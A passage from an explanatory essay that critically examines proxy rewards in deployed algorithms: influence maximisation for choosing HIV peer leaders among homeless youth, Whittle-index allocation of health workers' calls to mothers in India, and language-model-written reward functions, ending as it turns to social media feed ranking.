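If S is the set of leaders, f(S) is the average number of people who know the message at the end, including the leaders.

Suppose a centre can train two leaders and p is 0.5. A and B have the same four friends, who don't know each other. C has three other friends, who know nobody else. A and B have the most friends, so the popularity rule picks them. A shared friend then misses the message only if both leaders fail to pass it on, which has a probability of 0.25.

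f(A, B) = 2 + 4 × 0.75 = 5

If the centre picks A and C, the pair tell an average of 3.5 of their seven friends. Those friends can then pass the message on. Each of A's four friends has a 0.25 chance of hearing it from A and telling B, so B hears it with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 0.68. B then tells some of the friends whom A failed to tell, which adds another 0.58 people on average.

f(A, C) = 2 + 7 × 0.5 + 0.68 + 0.58 = 6.76

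Comparing every possible set soon becomes impractical, since there are about 60 trillion ways to choose 12 leaders from 80 youth. A greedy algorithm instead adds one leader at a time, always choosing the one who raises f the most. In the example, A and B each reach 4.26 people on average when chosen alone. Once A is a leader, adding B would raise the average by only 0.74, because A and B reach the same people, while adding C would raise it by 2.5.

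The cascade model has these diminishing returns on any network, and they limit how badly the greedy algorithm can do. Let OPT be the reach of the best possible set of k leaders. Adding that whole set to the leaders chosen so far would bring the reach up to at least OPT. Because returns diminish, adding just one of its members must close at least 1/k of the remaining gap to OPT, and the greedy choice does at least as well as that member. After k choices the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × OPT, which is less than OPT/e, so the greedy set reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of OPT. David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos proved this guarantee for influence maximisation in 2003. It applies to the modelled reach f(S), so it holds for real conversations only if messages spread roughly as the model assumes.

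### When nobody knows the spreading probability

No data existed from which the team could estimate p for these youth. A social media company can watch hundreds of messages spread through one network, but a single round of this programme takes months. CHANGE therefore looks for leaders who would do well whatever p turns out to be, an approach called robust optimisation. It chooses S to achieve

the maximum over S of [the minimum over p of f(S, p) / OPT(p)]

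where OPT(p) is the best reach anyone could achieve if they knew p. Suppose OPT is 20 people if p is low and 60 if p is high. One set of leaders would reach 20 people in the first case and 30 in the second, so its worst ratio is 0.5. Another would reach 18 and 54, which gives a ratio of 0.9 both times, and the formula picks this one. Without the division by OPT(p), the lowest p would always be the worst case, because fewer people hear the message. The first set would then win by 20 to 18, even though it reaches 24 fewer people if p is high.

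This problem is much harder than the original one, and no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best worst-case ratio. In the trial, CHANGE compromised by computing a lottery over sets of leaders whose average ratio was good for every p. It then drew several sets from the lottery and kept the best. The lottery is guaranteed to achieve at least (1 − 1/e)², or about 40%, of the best possible.

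In practice the exact value of p may not matter much. Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Influence Maximization in the Field*, tried a simpler method on two real networks of about 150 homeless youth each. Planning as if p were 0.2 kept at least 88.7% of the best possible reach on one network and 92.9% on the other, whatever the true p. The best leaders are close together in the well-connected core of the network when p is low, but more spread out when p is high, because a few leaders are then enough for the core and the rest do more good at the edges. But every plan put several leaders in the core, where most of the gain was.

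### What the pilots changed

The team first planned to get the friendship data from Facebook. This failed because some youth didn't use it, and many who did were not Facebook friends with the people they knew at the centre. Social workers had to interview the youth instead, and interviewing everyone at one centre could take a week or more. With CHANGE, they interview only a few randomly chosen youth and then one random friend of each. People with many friends are more likely to be named, so the second group tends to be better connected. In one pilot network, youth had 2.98 friends on average and a randomly chosen friend had 4.04. The team had earlier designed a more sophisticated method with better theoretical guarantees, but it required following chains of friends, and staff could find only 53% of the people the youth named.

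Many of the youth the team invited to become leaders also missed the training. An arrest or lack of bus fare could keep someone away. CHANGE assumes that each invited person attends with probability 0.5. It selects people to invite in small groups and plans each new group based on who attended from the previous one.

Even the interviews missed many friendships. At one centre the youth named 51 ties. Researchers' observations and staff members' reports suggested 69 ties, only eight of which the youth had named. Wilder and colleagues calculated that leaders chosen from the 51 named ties would achieve at least 87% of the reach possible with full information. That calculation uses the cascade model to score the leaders, so it can't show whether messages travel along the ties.

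The team compared two predecessors of CHANGE with the popularity rule in three pilots involving 173 youth. After three months, about 74% and 72% of the non-leaders who answered said that a leader had talked to them about HIV with the predecessors, against 35% with the popularity rule. In CHANGE's own pilot, the figure was 80% after one month, but only 34 of the 64 youth who enrolled gave follow-up data. The system had used interviews with just 12 of the 64.

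*Activating the "Breakfast Club"* (Hu, Wilder and colleagues, 2018) examined which youth in the three earlier pilots had heard the message. Of the 39 youth with a direct tie to a leader, 25 had heard it, as had 17 of the 25 with no path to any leader, even through other people. Under the cascade model, nobody in that second group could have heard it. The paper also paired youth who had heard the message with youth who hadn't, and checked whether the model gave the one who had heard a higher probability. It did so less than half the time on all three networks, even with p set to the value most favorable to the model. The paper proposed a different model in which leaders also approach people they don't know, and are less effective together if they are already friends. This model ranked 61% to 77% of pairs correctly.

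These results come from only 85 youth, and unrecorded friendships might explain some of them. Hu and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because interviews tend to capture the strongest ties, which should carry most messages. But the youth named only eight of the 69 ties that other people reported, so this explanation seems hard to rule out.

High reach doesn't confirm the cascade model either. In simulations on three other networks, Hu and colleagues chose leaders using one model of spreading and measured their reach under another. The leaders always achieved more than 90% of the best possible reach, probably because choosing leaders from several social circles increases reach under each model. CHANGE could therefore pick good leaders even if its cascade model is partly wrong.

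### The trial

*Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence* (Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that the team ran with 713 youth at three centres in Los Angeles from September 2016 to October 2018. In one arm, CHANGE chose the leaders. In another, the team chose the youth with the most friends. The third arm had no leaders and only the centres' usual services. Each arm ran once at each centre, for nine deployments in total. The team left six months between deployments at a centre so that most of the earlier youth would have moved on.

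Leaders attended a half-day of training and then had short check-ins with the team over seven weeks. They received $60 for the training and $20 for each check-in. For CHANGE, the team interviewed roughly 20% of the youth in that arm about their friendships. In the popularity arm, the team interviewed everyone so that the method could perform as well as possible.

The youth answered questions on a tablet at the start, after one month and after three months. The main outcomes were anal sex without a condom and vaginal sex without a condom in the past month. Rice and colleagues report the unadjusted rates in their results table, but their abstract gives somewhat different rates for anal sex.

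| Sex without a condom in the past month | At the start | After one month | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anal, CHANGE | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| Anal, popularity | 33% | 35% | 24% |
| Anal, no leaders | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Vaginal, CHANGE | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| Vaginal, popularity | 42% | 43% | 32% |
| Vaginal, no leaders | 46% | 35% | 40% |

Wilder and colleagues then adjusted for differences between the groups, including age, sex, housing and how risky each group's behaviour was at the start. They reported each kind of leader's effect as an odds ratio relative to having no leaders. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A rate of 24% means odds of about 0.32, and an odds ratio of 0.69 would lower the rate to about 18%.

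| Outcome | CHANGE, odds ratio (95% interval) | Popularity, odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom | 0.69 (0.49 to 0.98) | 0.80 (0.55 to 1.17) |
| Vaginal sex without a condom | 0.78 (0.57 to 1.04) | 0.88 (0.62 to 1.23) |

An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect. Only the interval for CHANGE and anal sex excludes 1, and only narrowly. Wilder and colleagues conclude that CHANGE was "substantially more effective" than the popularity method.

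### How far the results support CHANGE

These figures do not show that CHANGE worked better than popularity. Each odds ratio compares one kind of leader with no leaders, and neither report directly tests CHANGE against popularity. One result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two barely differ. The ratio of the two odds ratios is 0.69/0.80, or 0.86. A rough calculation from the published intervals, allowing for the control group that both comparisons share, gives it a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.3, so CHANGE may have been considerably better than popularity or somewhat worse.

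The unadjusted rates support the same conclusion. Over three months, the rate of anal sex without a condom fell by between nine and ten percentage points in both arms. The drop came sooner with CHANGE, which would be an advantage because many youth leave a centre within a few months. But the popularity arm started with higher rates, and the first 54 youth in it answered differently worded questions about condoms, so the difference between the arms at one month is hard to interpret.

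The small number of groups is also a problem. The team had to assign whole deployments to each arm because leaders talk to everyone at a centre, so each arm has only three groups of youth, and anything peculiar to one group affects everyone in it. The team didn't assign the deployments at random, and the arms differed at the start in sex, sexual orientation and housing. The statistical model adjusts for the centre but otherwise treats the youth in a deployment as independent of each other, even though the programme relies on their influencing each other.

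A small correlation would change the result. If the answers within a deployment had a correlation of 0.01, and 50 youth from each deployment returned for follow-up, the variance would be 1 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.49 times as large. The interval for CHANGE and anal sex would then run from about 0.45 to 1.05, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

Of the 713 youth, 245 missed the one-month survey, 300 missed the three-month survey and 180 missed both. Wilder and colleagues found no significant link between dropping out and risky behaviour at the start, but Rice and colleagues found that youth in the popularity arm were more likely than those in the control arm to miss both surveys. Youth who knew less about HIV were also more likely to miss both.

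All the outcomes are also self-reported. Wilder and colleagues expect any bias to affect the three arms equally. This seems reasonable when comparing the two arms with leaders, but less so when comparing them with the control arm. Youth whose friends have spent weeks urging them to use condoms may be more reluctant to admit that they didn't.

CHANGE needs about a fifth as many interviews as the other method, so a centre might sensibly prefer it even if the two worked equally well.

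### Whether information was the reason

Even if risky behaviour did fall, that doesn't show that maximising f(S) caused the fall. The trial results cover behaviour and knowledge, but not how many youth heard from a leader. The closest measure of information is a six-question quiz about HIV. Scores rose in both arms with leaders compared with the control arm. But when Rice and colleagues separated the leaders from everyone else, most of the gain was among the leaders, and the gain among the others was not significant. HIV testing, which the leaders also promoted, increased in all three arms, and no faster in the two with leaders.

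Anal sex without a condom still fell in the CHANGE arm after the same separation, with an odds ratio of 0.67 (0.46 to 0.95). Perhaps the leaders changed what their friends thought was normal without teaching them many new facts. In that case, the number of youth who receive information would be a useful proxy only because the same conversations also create social pressure. Chance could also explain why one outcome improved and the related ones didn't. Health programmes that count how many calls people listen to rely on a similar assumption that engagement leads to better health.

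Instead of using CHANGE or choosing the most popular youth, a centre could pick leaders at random or ask the youth to nominate them. Wilder and colleagues describe the evidence up to 2020 as mixed. In a trial by Kim and colleagues (2015), nominated leaders did no better than random ones on some outcomes and only slightly better on others. Banerjee and colleagues (2019) found a significant benefit from nomination, but Chin, Eckles and Ugander (2018), using improved statistical methods, found no measurable benefit. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018) showed that in some theoretical networks, training slightly more leaders, chosen at random, works better than mapping the network carefully. Staff at a drop-in centre could use the time they spend on interviews to train another leader or two.

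The trial had no arm with random leaders, so its results can't distinguish the effect of CHANGE's calculations from the effect of having trained leaders at all. The two reports analyse the same youth, so the second is not a replication of the first. Repeating the trial would be more informative with an added arm with random leaders, many more deployments and a record of who heard the message.

### Testing on users the designers wrote

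Despite these weaknesses, the trial could have gone against CHANGE, because the youth were free to ignore their leaders. Many systems for influencing people have faced only simulated people. Wu, Li and Bai (2022), in *GAC*, built a program that divides a budget among the users of a social network to persuade as many as possible to choose a particular option, such as buying a product. It learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward for each user is

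r = α × (1 + (n_out − n_in) / N) + ((α + 1) / 2) × (B − cost) / B

Here α is 1 if the user chooses the option and −1 otherwise, n_out is the number of people the user can influence, n_in is the number who can influence the user, N is the size of the network and B is the budget. Suppose a user in a network of 100 people can influence ten others, and four can influence her. If she accepts an incentive worth a fifth of the budget, the reward is 1.06 + 0.8 = 1.86. If she refuses, it is −1.06. The formula gives well-connected users more weight because the designers chose to value them more highly.

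The simulated users also follow a formula. Each one scores every option by adding a personal preference, the influence of neighbours who chose that option last time, and any incentive on offer, then picks the option with the highest score. The formula comes from earlier work by two of the same researchers. The preferences and strengths of influence are random. The connections come from three real networks, one of which records which of 62 bottlenose dolphins, rather than people, spent time together. GAC persuaded more simulated users than the rival methods on all three networks.

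This is a real computational result, because the program had to learn how to spend the budget without seeing anyone's preferences. But it provides little evidence about people. The simulator is built on the assumption that influence flows along the recorded ties and adds up, and the reward favours users with many outgoing ties. The validation is therefore circular, because it tests GAC against the same idea that guided its design. Simulated users can do only what the designers included, so the test can't reveal that a payment offends someone, that people resent being targets, or that a friend's example matters less than it does in the formula.

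*Learning to Make Friends* (Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu, 2025) replaced formula-driven users with 30 language-model agents. The agents discussed climate change over 15 rounds. Their rewards represent five motives that earlier research had found in social media users: social interaction, seeking information, self-presentation, coordination and emotional support. The total reward is a weighted sum, and the designers can vary the weights to represent different kinds of user.

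Each motive also needed a formula. For emotional support, a program rates the tone of every message an agent receives, from −1 (hostile) to 1 (supportive). The reward is the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An agent that receives one fully supportive message scores 1, while an agent that receives nine such messages and one fully hostile one scores 0.9, though few people would call the second agent less well supported. An agent that receives no messages scores 0, the same as one that receives only fully hostile messages. The agents' rewards generally rose over the rounds, but this shows only that the agents got better at satisfying the formulas.

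As a partial outside check, Schneider and colleagues compared the friendships that formed among the agents with statistics from real social networks, such as how many of the possible ties exist and how often two friends of one person know each other. One of their two methods for updating ties often produced values close to the real ranges, though the networks divided less clearly into separate communities than real ones do. The results also varied with the cut-off above which a tie counted as a friendship. Matching totals is weak evidence about the process behind them, as Hu and colleagues found when they reproduced any level of reach in the older models by adjusting one parameter. Schneider and colleagues also note that their simulation was small, was repeated a limited number of times and started unrealistically with no existing ties.

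Simulations are still useful for discarding bad algorithms with little effort, and the CHANGE team used them that way. They are more informative when they are based on measurements, such as the radar tracks used to simulate aircraft encounters. However, in a simulation of the cascade model, no message can reach a youth who has no path to a leader, whereas in the pilots 17 of 25 such youth heard one.

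## Allocating health workers' calls to new and expectant mothers

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, runs a programme called mMitra that calls pregnant women and new mothers on their mobile phones every week with about a minute of recorded health advice. The advice suits each woman's stage of pregnancy or the age of her baby, and the calls continue for a year after the birth. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Many gradually stop listening, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. A health worker can phone a woman to encourage her and answer her questions, but ARMMAN doesn't have enough staff to phone everyone.

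The calls are meant to improve the health of mothers and infants. ARMMAN does not routinely measure their health, but its phone system records how long each woman listens to each message. Milind Tambe, one of the computer scientists behind CHANGE, worked with ARMMAN and Google researchers on a system that chooses whom to phone to maximise listening. As in CHANGE, the proxy reward is exposure to health information, but here the designers can observe it every week instead of having to estimate it.

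### Who gains most from a call

The team first used the call records of more than 300,000 women to predict who would stop listening. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports that acting on these predictions raised engagement by 61% in a pilot. But a call won't necessarily help a woman who is likely to stop listening. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) gives two other reasons for changing to a different model: the high-risk group can be too large to phone, and a single prediction doesn't show whom to phone this week and whom to leave until later.

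The new model was a restless multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces many machines and can pull only a few arms at a time, and "restless" means that the machines change state even when nobody plays them. Here each woman is an arm, with her own small Markov decision process. Each week she is either engaging, if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, or not engaging. The reward is 1 for an engaging week and 0 otherwise. The action is to phone her or not, and health workers can phone at most K women a week. The system maximises the total reward from all the women, counting each later week slightly less than the one before.

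Solving this exactly is infeasible for a large group, because 7,668 women have 2^7,668 possible combinations of states. In 1988, Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut that, applied here, treats each woman separately.

1. Imagine that the planner earns a payment λ in every week when nobody phones this woman.
2. For her current state, compare the expected total reward from phoning her now with the total from not phoning, assuming the best decisions afterwards.
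3. Find the smallest λ that makes the two totals equal. This is her Whittle index, and a computer finds it by repeatedly halving a range of possible values.
4. Each week, phone the K women with the highest indices.

Suppose Meera and Sunita have both stopped listening and there is time for one call. A call would raise Meera's chance of listening next week from 5% to 10%, and Sunita's from 30% to 60%. Once they are listening, Meera has a 60% chance of listening again the following week and Sunita has an 80% chance, with or without a call. Each week counts 0.9 times as much as the week before.

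Let D be the extra reward, from a given week onwards, if a woman is listening in that week. She earns 1 point in the week itself and is more likely to be listening a week later, which is again worth D. For Sunita, the chance of listening a week later is 0.8 instead of 0.3, so

D = 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.3) × D, which gives D = 1 / (1 − 0.45) = 1.82

A call raises Sunita's chance of listening next week by 0.3, so her index is 0.9 × 0.3 × 1.82, or 0.49. For Meera, D is 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.55), or 1.98, but a call raises her chance by only 0.05, so her index is 0.09. The system phones Sunita, although Meera is much less likely to listen.

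The index also depends on how long a call's effect lasts. Suppose Lata has a 50% chance of listening in any week, whatever she did the week before, and a call would raise it to 90% for one week. The immediate gain is 0.4, larger than Sunita's 0.3, but it disappears after a week, so D is 1 and Lata's index is only 0.36. Mate and colleagues simulated groups that mixed women who return on their own with women who may leave for good once they stop. A rule based only on effects one week ahead did worse than random calls in some of these groups, while the Whittle index did well in all of them.

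The planner needs each woman's probabilities to use the index, but no woman stays in the programme long enough for the planner to estimate hers. Mate and colleagues grouped 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters according to how their listening changed from week to week without calls. They trained a model to assign new participants to a cluster from details such as age, education, income and who owns the phone. Everyone in a cluster gets the same probabilities, so the system needs only 80 index values, one for each state in each cluster. A few clusters had no records of what happened after a call, so the team estimated the missing probabilities with a rule of thumb.

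### Field trials of the calls

In April 2021 the team randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups. In the first, health workers phoned the women with the highest Whittle indices. In the second, they phoned the same number of women in order of enrolment, as non-profits often do. In the third, the control group, ARMMAN added no calls. Women in every group still received the recorded messages and could request a call. The trial lasted seven weeks, and health workers made an average of 225 calls a week in each of the first two groups.

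Mate and colleagues counted how many fewer women were listening each week than at the start, and added up these weekly drops. The control group's total was 1,944 lost listening weeks. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial with 9,000 women that used the same measure. Health workers made 300 calls a week for six weeks in each of two groups, and the control group lost 1,765 listening weeks.

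| Trial | How the system chose whom to phone | Women in group | Listening weeks saved compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Whittle index | 7,668 | 622 (32%) |
| 2021 | Order of enrolment | 7,668 | 101 (5%) |
| Later | Whittle index, trained for accurate predictions | 3,000 | 181 (10%) |
| Later | Whittle index, trained for good decisions | 3,000 | 560 (31%) |

The group phoned in order of enrolment shows what the same number of calls achieves without the calculation, a comparison that the CHANGE trial lacked. In 2021, the Whittle index group did better than the control group with a p-value of 0.044, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the calls had no effect. It did better than the group phoned in order of enrolment with a p-value of 0.098. Mate and colleagues count this as significant, but it is above the usual limit of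 0.05. The effect is also modest, as about 1,575 calls saved 622 listening weeks over the seven weeks, or 0.4 weeks per call.

The last two rows of the table differ in how the team trained the model that predicts each woman's probabilities. The usual method makes the predictions as accurate as possible and then computes the indices, which wastes effort on accuracy that doesn't affect who gets a call. An error in Meera's probabilities is harmless while her index is far below the cut-off, but a small error for a woman near the cut-off can change who gets a call. Decision-focused learning instead uses past records to estimate how much listening the resulting calls would have produced, and adjusts the model to increase that amount. It saved about three times as many listening weeks as the usual method. But Whittle-index calling with ordinary training saved 32% in one trial and 10% in the other,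 so the exact percentages probably depend a lot on the group of women and on details of the model.

In April 2022, ARMMAN began using the system, named SAHELI after a Hindi word for a female friend. At the start of each week, SAHELI produced a list of women, which an app divided among the health workers. When the project ended in summer 2025, the system had served more than 350,000 mothers.

### Whether more listening improved health

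In these trials, calls increased listening, a surrogate outcome in medical terms. Earlier studies by Hegde and Doshi (2016) and by Murthy and colleagues (2020) gave some reason to think that listening matters, because they found that mMitra's messages improve mothers' knowledge and care of their infants. But those studies tested the messages as a whole, and a health worker's call adds only a little more listening.

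Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, measured how much a call increased the time women spent listening to messages. They randomly divided 60,464 women into a group eligible for calls and a control group. They ran the algorithm on both groups, but in the control group it only marked the women it would have chosen. A call increased listening by an average of 7.43 seconds per message over the next 12 messages, or about 89 seconds in total, with a 95% interval of 46 to 133 seconds.

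Interviewers later asked 3,376 of the women 20 questions about their health practices and knowledge. The main comparison used 218 pairs. In each pair, the woman who had received a call had moved up at least one quarter of the ranking for listening, but her match in the control group didn't have to meet this condition. Women who start listening more may have become more interested in their health for other reasons, so the comparison is biased in favour of the calls. Even so, the difference in the combined score had a p-value of 0.13. Differences were smaller when the researchers included everyone they could match. Dasgupta and colleagues didn't claim a significant effect on health behaviour, and started a larger trial.

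That trial is the most direct test of the proxy so far. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (*Beyond Listenership*, 2025) enrolled 34,453 women in three monthly cohorts and again randomly divided them into two groups. Listening fell by 8.5% in the control group and rose by 3.6% in the group with calls. Interviewers, who didn't know each woman's group, then asked 23 questions about health and the programme. Far fewer women took the survey than enrolled.

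| Stage | Group with calls | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the algorithm | 4,495 | 4,495 |
| Answered the health worker's call | 3,469 | No call made, so all remained |
| Also gave birth after the date of the call | 1,496 | 1,901 |
| Answered the survey | 701 | 850 |

Dasgupta and colleagues matched women in the two groups who had similar Whittle indices. The first three rows below are the questions they highlight. The results cover the October and November cohorts.

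| Answer | Control group | Group with calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
| Knew the baby's birth weight | 99.1% | 99.3% | 1.000 |
| Took enough iron tablets during pregnancy | 83.6% | 82.7% | 0.777 |
| Could name the pill that prevents anaemia | 45.7% | 43.1% | 0.473 |

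The paper describes all three highlighted results as statistically significant, but the p-value for iron is above 0.05. With 23 questions, there would also be roughly a 30% chance of getting two or more p-values below 0.05 if the calls had no effect and the answers were independent. The December cohort, more than a third of the women, showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that this cohort already listened more, so extra listening may have taught them little. This explanation is plausible, but the calls increased listening in December too, and leaving the cohort out makes the results look stronger.

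The groups in the survey weren't quite comparable either. The group with calls excluded the roughly 23% of chosen women who didn't answer the health worker's call, and who may well be harder to reach and less interested in the programme. The control group still contained women like them, because it included everyone the algorithm would have chosen. Matching on the Whittle index doesn't solve this, because two women with the same index can differ in how readily they answer the phone. The survey reduces the problem somewhat, since women in both groups had to answer the phone to take part.

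The result with the smallest p-value is also the hardest to explain. A mother scored a point if her baby weighed at least 2.5 kg, so the question measured the baby's health, though the paper presents the result as evidence that mothers knew more about their babies. Nearly all the mothers in both groups knew the birth weight. Taken at face value, the result means that one phone call cut the share of babies below 2.5 kg from 23.4% to 16.4%. But the women in the two groups took similar amounts of iron and calcium during pregnancy. Differences between the women who remained in each group seem at least as likely to explain the result as the calls.

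The tablet results are more plausibly an effect of the calls, although they rely on the women's own reports. But a conversation with a health worker could encourage a woman to take her tablets even if she never listened to another message. The control group had no such conversation, so the trial can't show that listening was the reason. The trial also had no group in which health workers phoned women at random or in order of enrolment. Choosing women to maximise listening may therefore be no better for their health than choosing them in a simpler way.

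In their 2026 review, Verma and colleagues conclude that the extra engagement "translates directly" into better health behaviours. This claim is too strong for the evidence. A rise of five or six percentage points in the use of supplements would be worthwhile, and the trial doesn't rule it out. A much clearer test would compare all the women chosen in each group, whether or not they answered the call, on two or three outcomes named in advance.

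### Turning a request into reward code

The reward of 1 per listening week is the same for every woman. ARMMAN regards about half of its participants as high-risk because they have little schooling, a low family income or no phone of their own. A woman like Meera could be high-risk and still have a low index, because a single call rarely changes what she does. Giving a group priority requires changing the reward, and a health official who knows which women to favour may not know how to write the new reward.

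In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used Google's language model Gemini Pro to write the reward from a plain-English request. Their method repeats three steps.

1. Propose: the language model receives the request, a list of recorded features such as age band and income, and notes on the programming language. It writes candidate reward functions as code.
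2. Simulate: a program trains a calling policy on each candidate and tries it on simulated women. It reports what share of the listening weeks came from each age, income and education group.
3. Reflect: the language model reads these shares and picks the candidate that best fits the request. The chosen code then becomes an example in the prompt for the next round.

One request was to favour the oldest women. Let s be 1 in a listening week and 0 otherwise, and let "oldest" be 1 for women in the oldest age band and 0 for the rest. The researchers' own reward was 0.1s + 2s × oldest, which gives 2.1 points for a listening week by one of the oldest women and 0.1 for one by anyone else. In an example from Behari and colleagues, the language model first wrote 0.6s + 0.4s × oldest, which gives 1 and 0.6 points respectively. After reflection, it wrote s + 0.2s × oldest, which gives 1.2 and 1. Both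 of the model's rewards use the right feature, but the second favours the oldest women less, so in this case reflection moved the weights further from the researchers' reward.

Reflection helped on average. Behari and colleagues tested 16 requests on simulations built from the records of 7,668 women. They scored each policy by their own reward, with 0 for random calls and 1 for a policy trained on that reward. Policies trained on the ordinary reward, which ignores the request, scored 0.57. Policies trained on the language model's rewards scored 0.87 without reflection and 0.93 with it.

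These scores measure agreement with the researchers' reading of each request, and some requests can be read in several ways. For "technically challenged" women, the researchers' reward favoured those who used a phone belonging to their husband or family. In one attempt, the language model also favoured women who couldn't read or who wanted evening calls. An official might have agreed with either version, but none judged the results. The test was entirely simulated, and Behari and colleagues say any real use would first need field testing and ethical approval.

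### Combining conflicting goals

When a request favours both low-income women and older women, the two groups compete for a limited number of calls. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found that the Decision-Language Model handled such requests unpredictably. It sometimes chose a reward that helped one group a lot and harmed the other, even when another candidate reward was better for both.

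Their Social Choice Language Model keeps the language model as the author of candidate rewards but takes the final choice away from it. It splits the request into clauses and gives every candidate a separate score for each clause. To get the scores, it runs the candidate's calling policy in simulation and measures the percentage gain over the ordinary policy, using a reward written for that clause alone. A rule from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, then selects the winner. The user picks one of three rules:

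- utilitarian: choose the candidate with the highest sum of scores
- Nash: choose the candidate with the highest product of scores
- egalitarian: choose the candidate whose lowest score is highest.

Suppose there are three candidate rewards, with these percentage gains.

| Candidate | Low-income women | Older women | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 2 | **22** | 40 | 2 |
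| Y | 14 | 6 | 20 | **84** | 6 |
| Z | 8 | 8 | 16 | 64 | **8** |

The utilitarian rule selects X, which does the most good in total but very little for older women. The egalitarian rule selects Z, which lowers the score for low-income women by 12 points to raise the score for older women by 6. The Nash rule selects Y, which falls between the two. The scores don't show which choice is right, so someone still has to decide how much inequality between the groups is acceptable.

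The choice can also depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose older women had listened half as much under the ordinary policy. The same added weeks of listening would then be twice the percentage gain, and older women's scores would be 4, 12 and 16. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules would switch to Y. The Nash rule would still pick Y, because doubling older women's scores doubles every product and leaves the order of the products unchanged.

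The same rules can combine several people's preferences, with each person's scores taking the place of a clause. Counting votes can fail. Suppose one official ranks the candidates X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no reward function can represent them. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem applies to any rule that combines rankings of three or more options.

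Scores avoid this problem because they show the strength of each person's preferences as well as their order. But one official's 8 may not mean the same as another's, and officials can exaggerate. If the official who speaks for older women doubles all her scores, the utilitarian rule switches from X to Y, which she prefers. Officials can discuss what their scores mean and challenge exaggeration, but a formula uses the scores as given. Verma and colleagues suggest that their method could handle requests from several users, but they tested it only on the clauses of a single request.

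They compared it with the Decision-Language Model, a version of that model with worked examples in its prompt, and a single request to the language model. The tests used 12 two-part requests and simulated groups of 2,100 women, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. With scores from simulation, all three rules beat the alternatives on both the total gain and the gain of the less favoured group. In another test, the researchers added clauses asking the system not to shift listening between groups that the request hadn't mentioned. These unintended shifts fell from 0.316 to 0.099 on their scale, without reducing the gain for the favoured groups. Adding the same clauses to the Decision-Language Model's requests barely changed its shifts.

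Verma and colleagues also proved that if every score is within a factor α of the truth, the chosen reward loses at most a fraction 1 − α² of the best possible result under the chosen rule. With α at 0.9, the loss is at most 19%. This limit doesn't apply if the language model misunderstands a clause and writes the wrong reward for scoring it, because the error can then be any size.

All of this work also took place in simulation. ARMMAN's records supplied the women's features and how they listened when no health worker called, but had too little data on what happens after a call, so the researchers generated the probabilities for that artificially. The gains therefore show that the method chooses well in the simulated programme, but may be weak evidence of how much real calls would help each group.

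### Learning from unreliable comparisons

Training the language model on comparisons can also improve the rewards. Someone reads a request and two candidate reward functions and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write functions like it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without first building a separate model of the preferences. But judging a reward function requires predicting whom it will lead health workers to phone, which is hard, so the comparisons contain many mistakes.

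*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) modifies DPO to allow for this. Let q be the share of judgements that favour the first of two rewards. The method assumes that the true share could be anywhere within √(ρ × q × (1 − q)) of q, and trains the language model on whichever value in that range is worst for its current preference. With ρ at 0.1, the range is 0.34 to 0.66 when the judgements split 5 to 5, and 0.81 to 0.99 when they split 9 to 1. If the judgements are unanimous, the range is a single point. The change therefore discourages confidence mainly where the judges disagree.

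Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on 9,500 pairs of rewards for 190 requests, using simulations based on ARMMAN's data. They compared the policies from the model's new rewards with those from rewards in the training data. With the original preferences, ordinary DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and the robust method won 35.3%. When they mixed in reversed preferences at a rate of 30%, ordinary DPO fell to 45.0% and the robust method rose to 63.9%.

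A robust method should lose less than others when the data get worse, but there is no obvious reason for its win rate to jump from 35.3% to 63.9%. The jump suggests that the win rates are unreliable, perhaps because they vary a lot between training runs. Another problem is that the preferences came from another language model, GPT-4o mini, which also judged the final comparisons. To get the preferences, the researchers asked it about each pair ten times. The ten answers measure how consistent it is, but it could be consistently wrong about what a health official wants.

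## Ranking posts in a social media feed

ARMMAN can record how long a woman listens to a message but not whether the advice helped her. Social media companies have the same difficulty on a far larger scale. They log every click, reply and share, but the logs don't show whether a post informed someone, cheered her up or drew her into a pointless quarrel. When a user opens Facebook or X (called Twitter until July 2023), the company has many more posts than she can read, so a program ranks them to produce her feed.

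Companies rank feeds mainly by engagement, which covers any recorded response to a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes how companies tune feeds to increase measures such as visit length and the number of return visits. Engagement is a proxy for both the company's revenue and the user's satisfaction, which don't always rise together.

### How staff build a score

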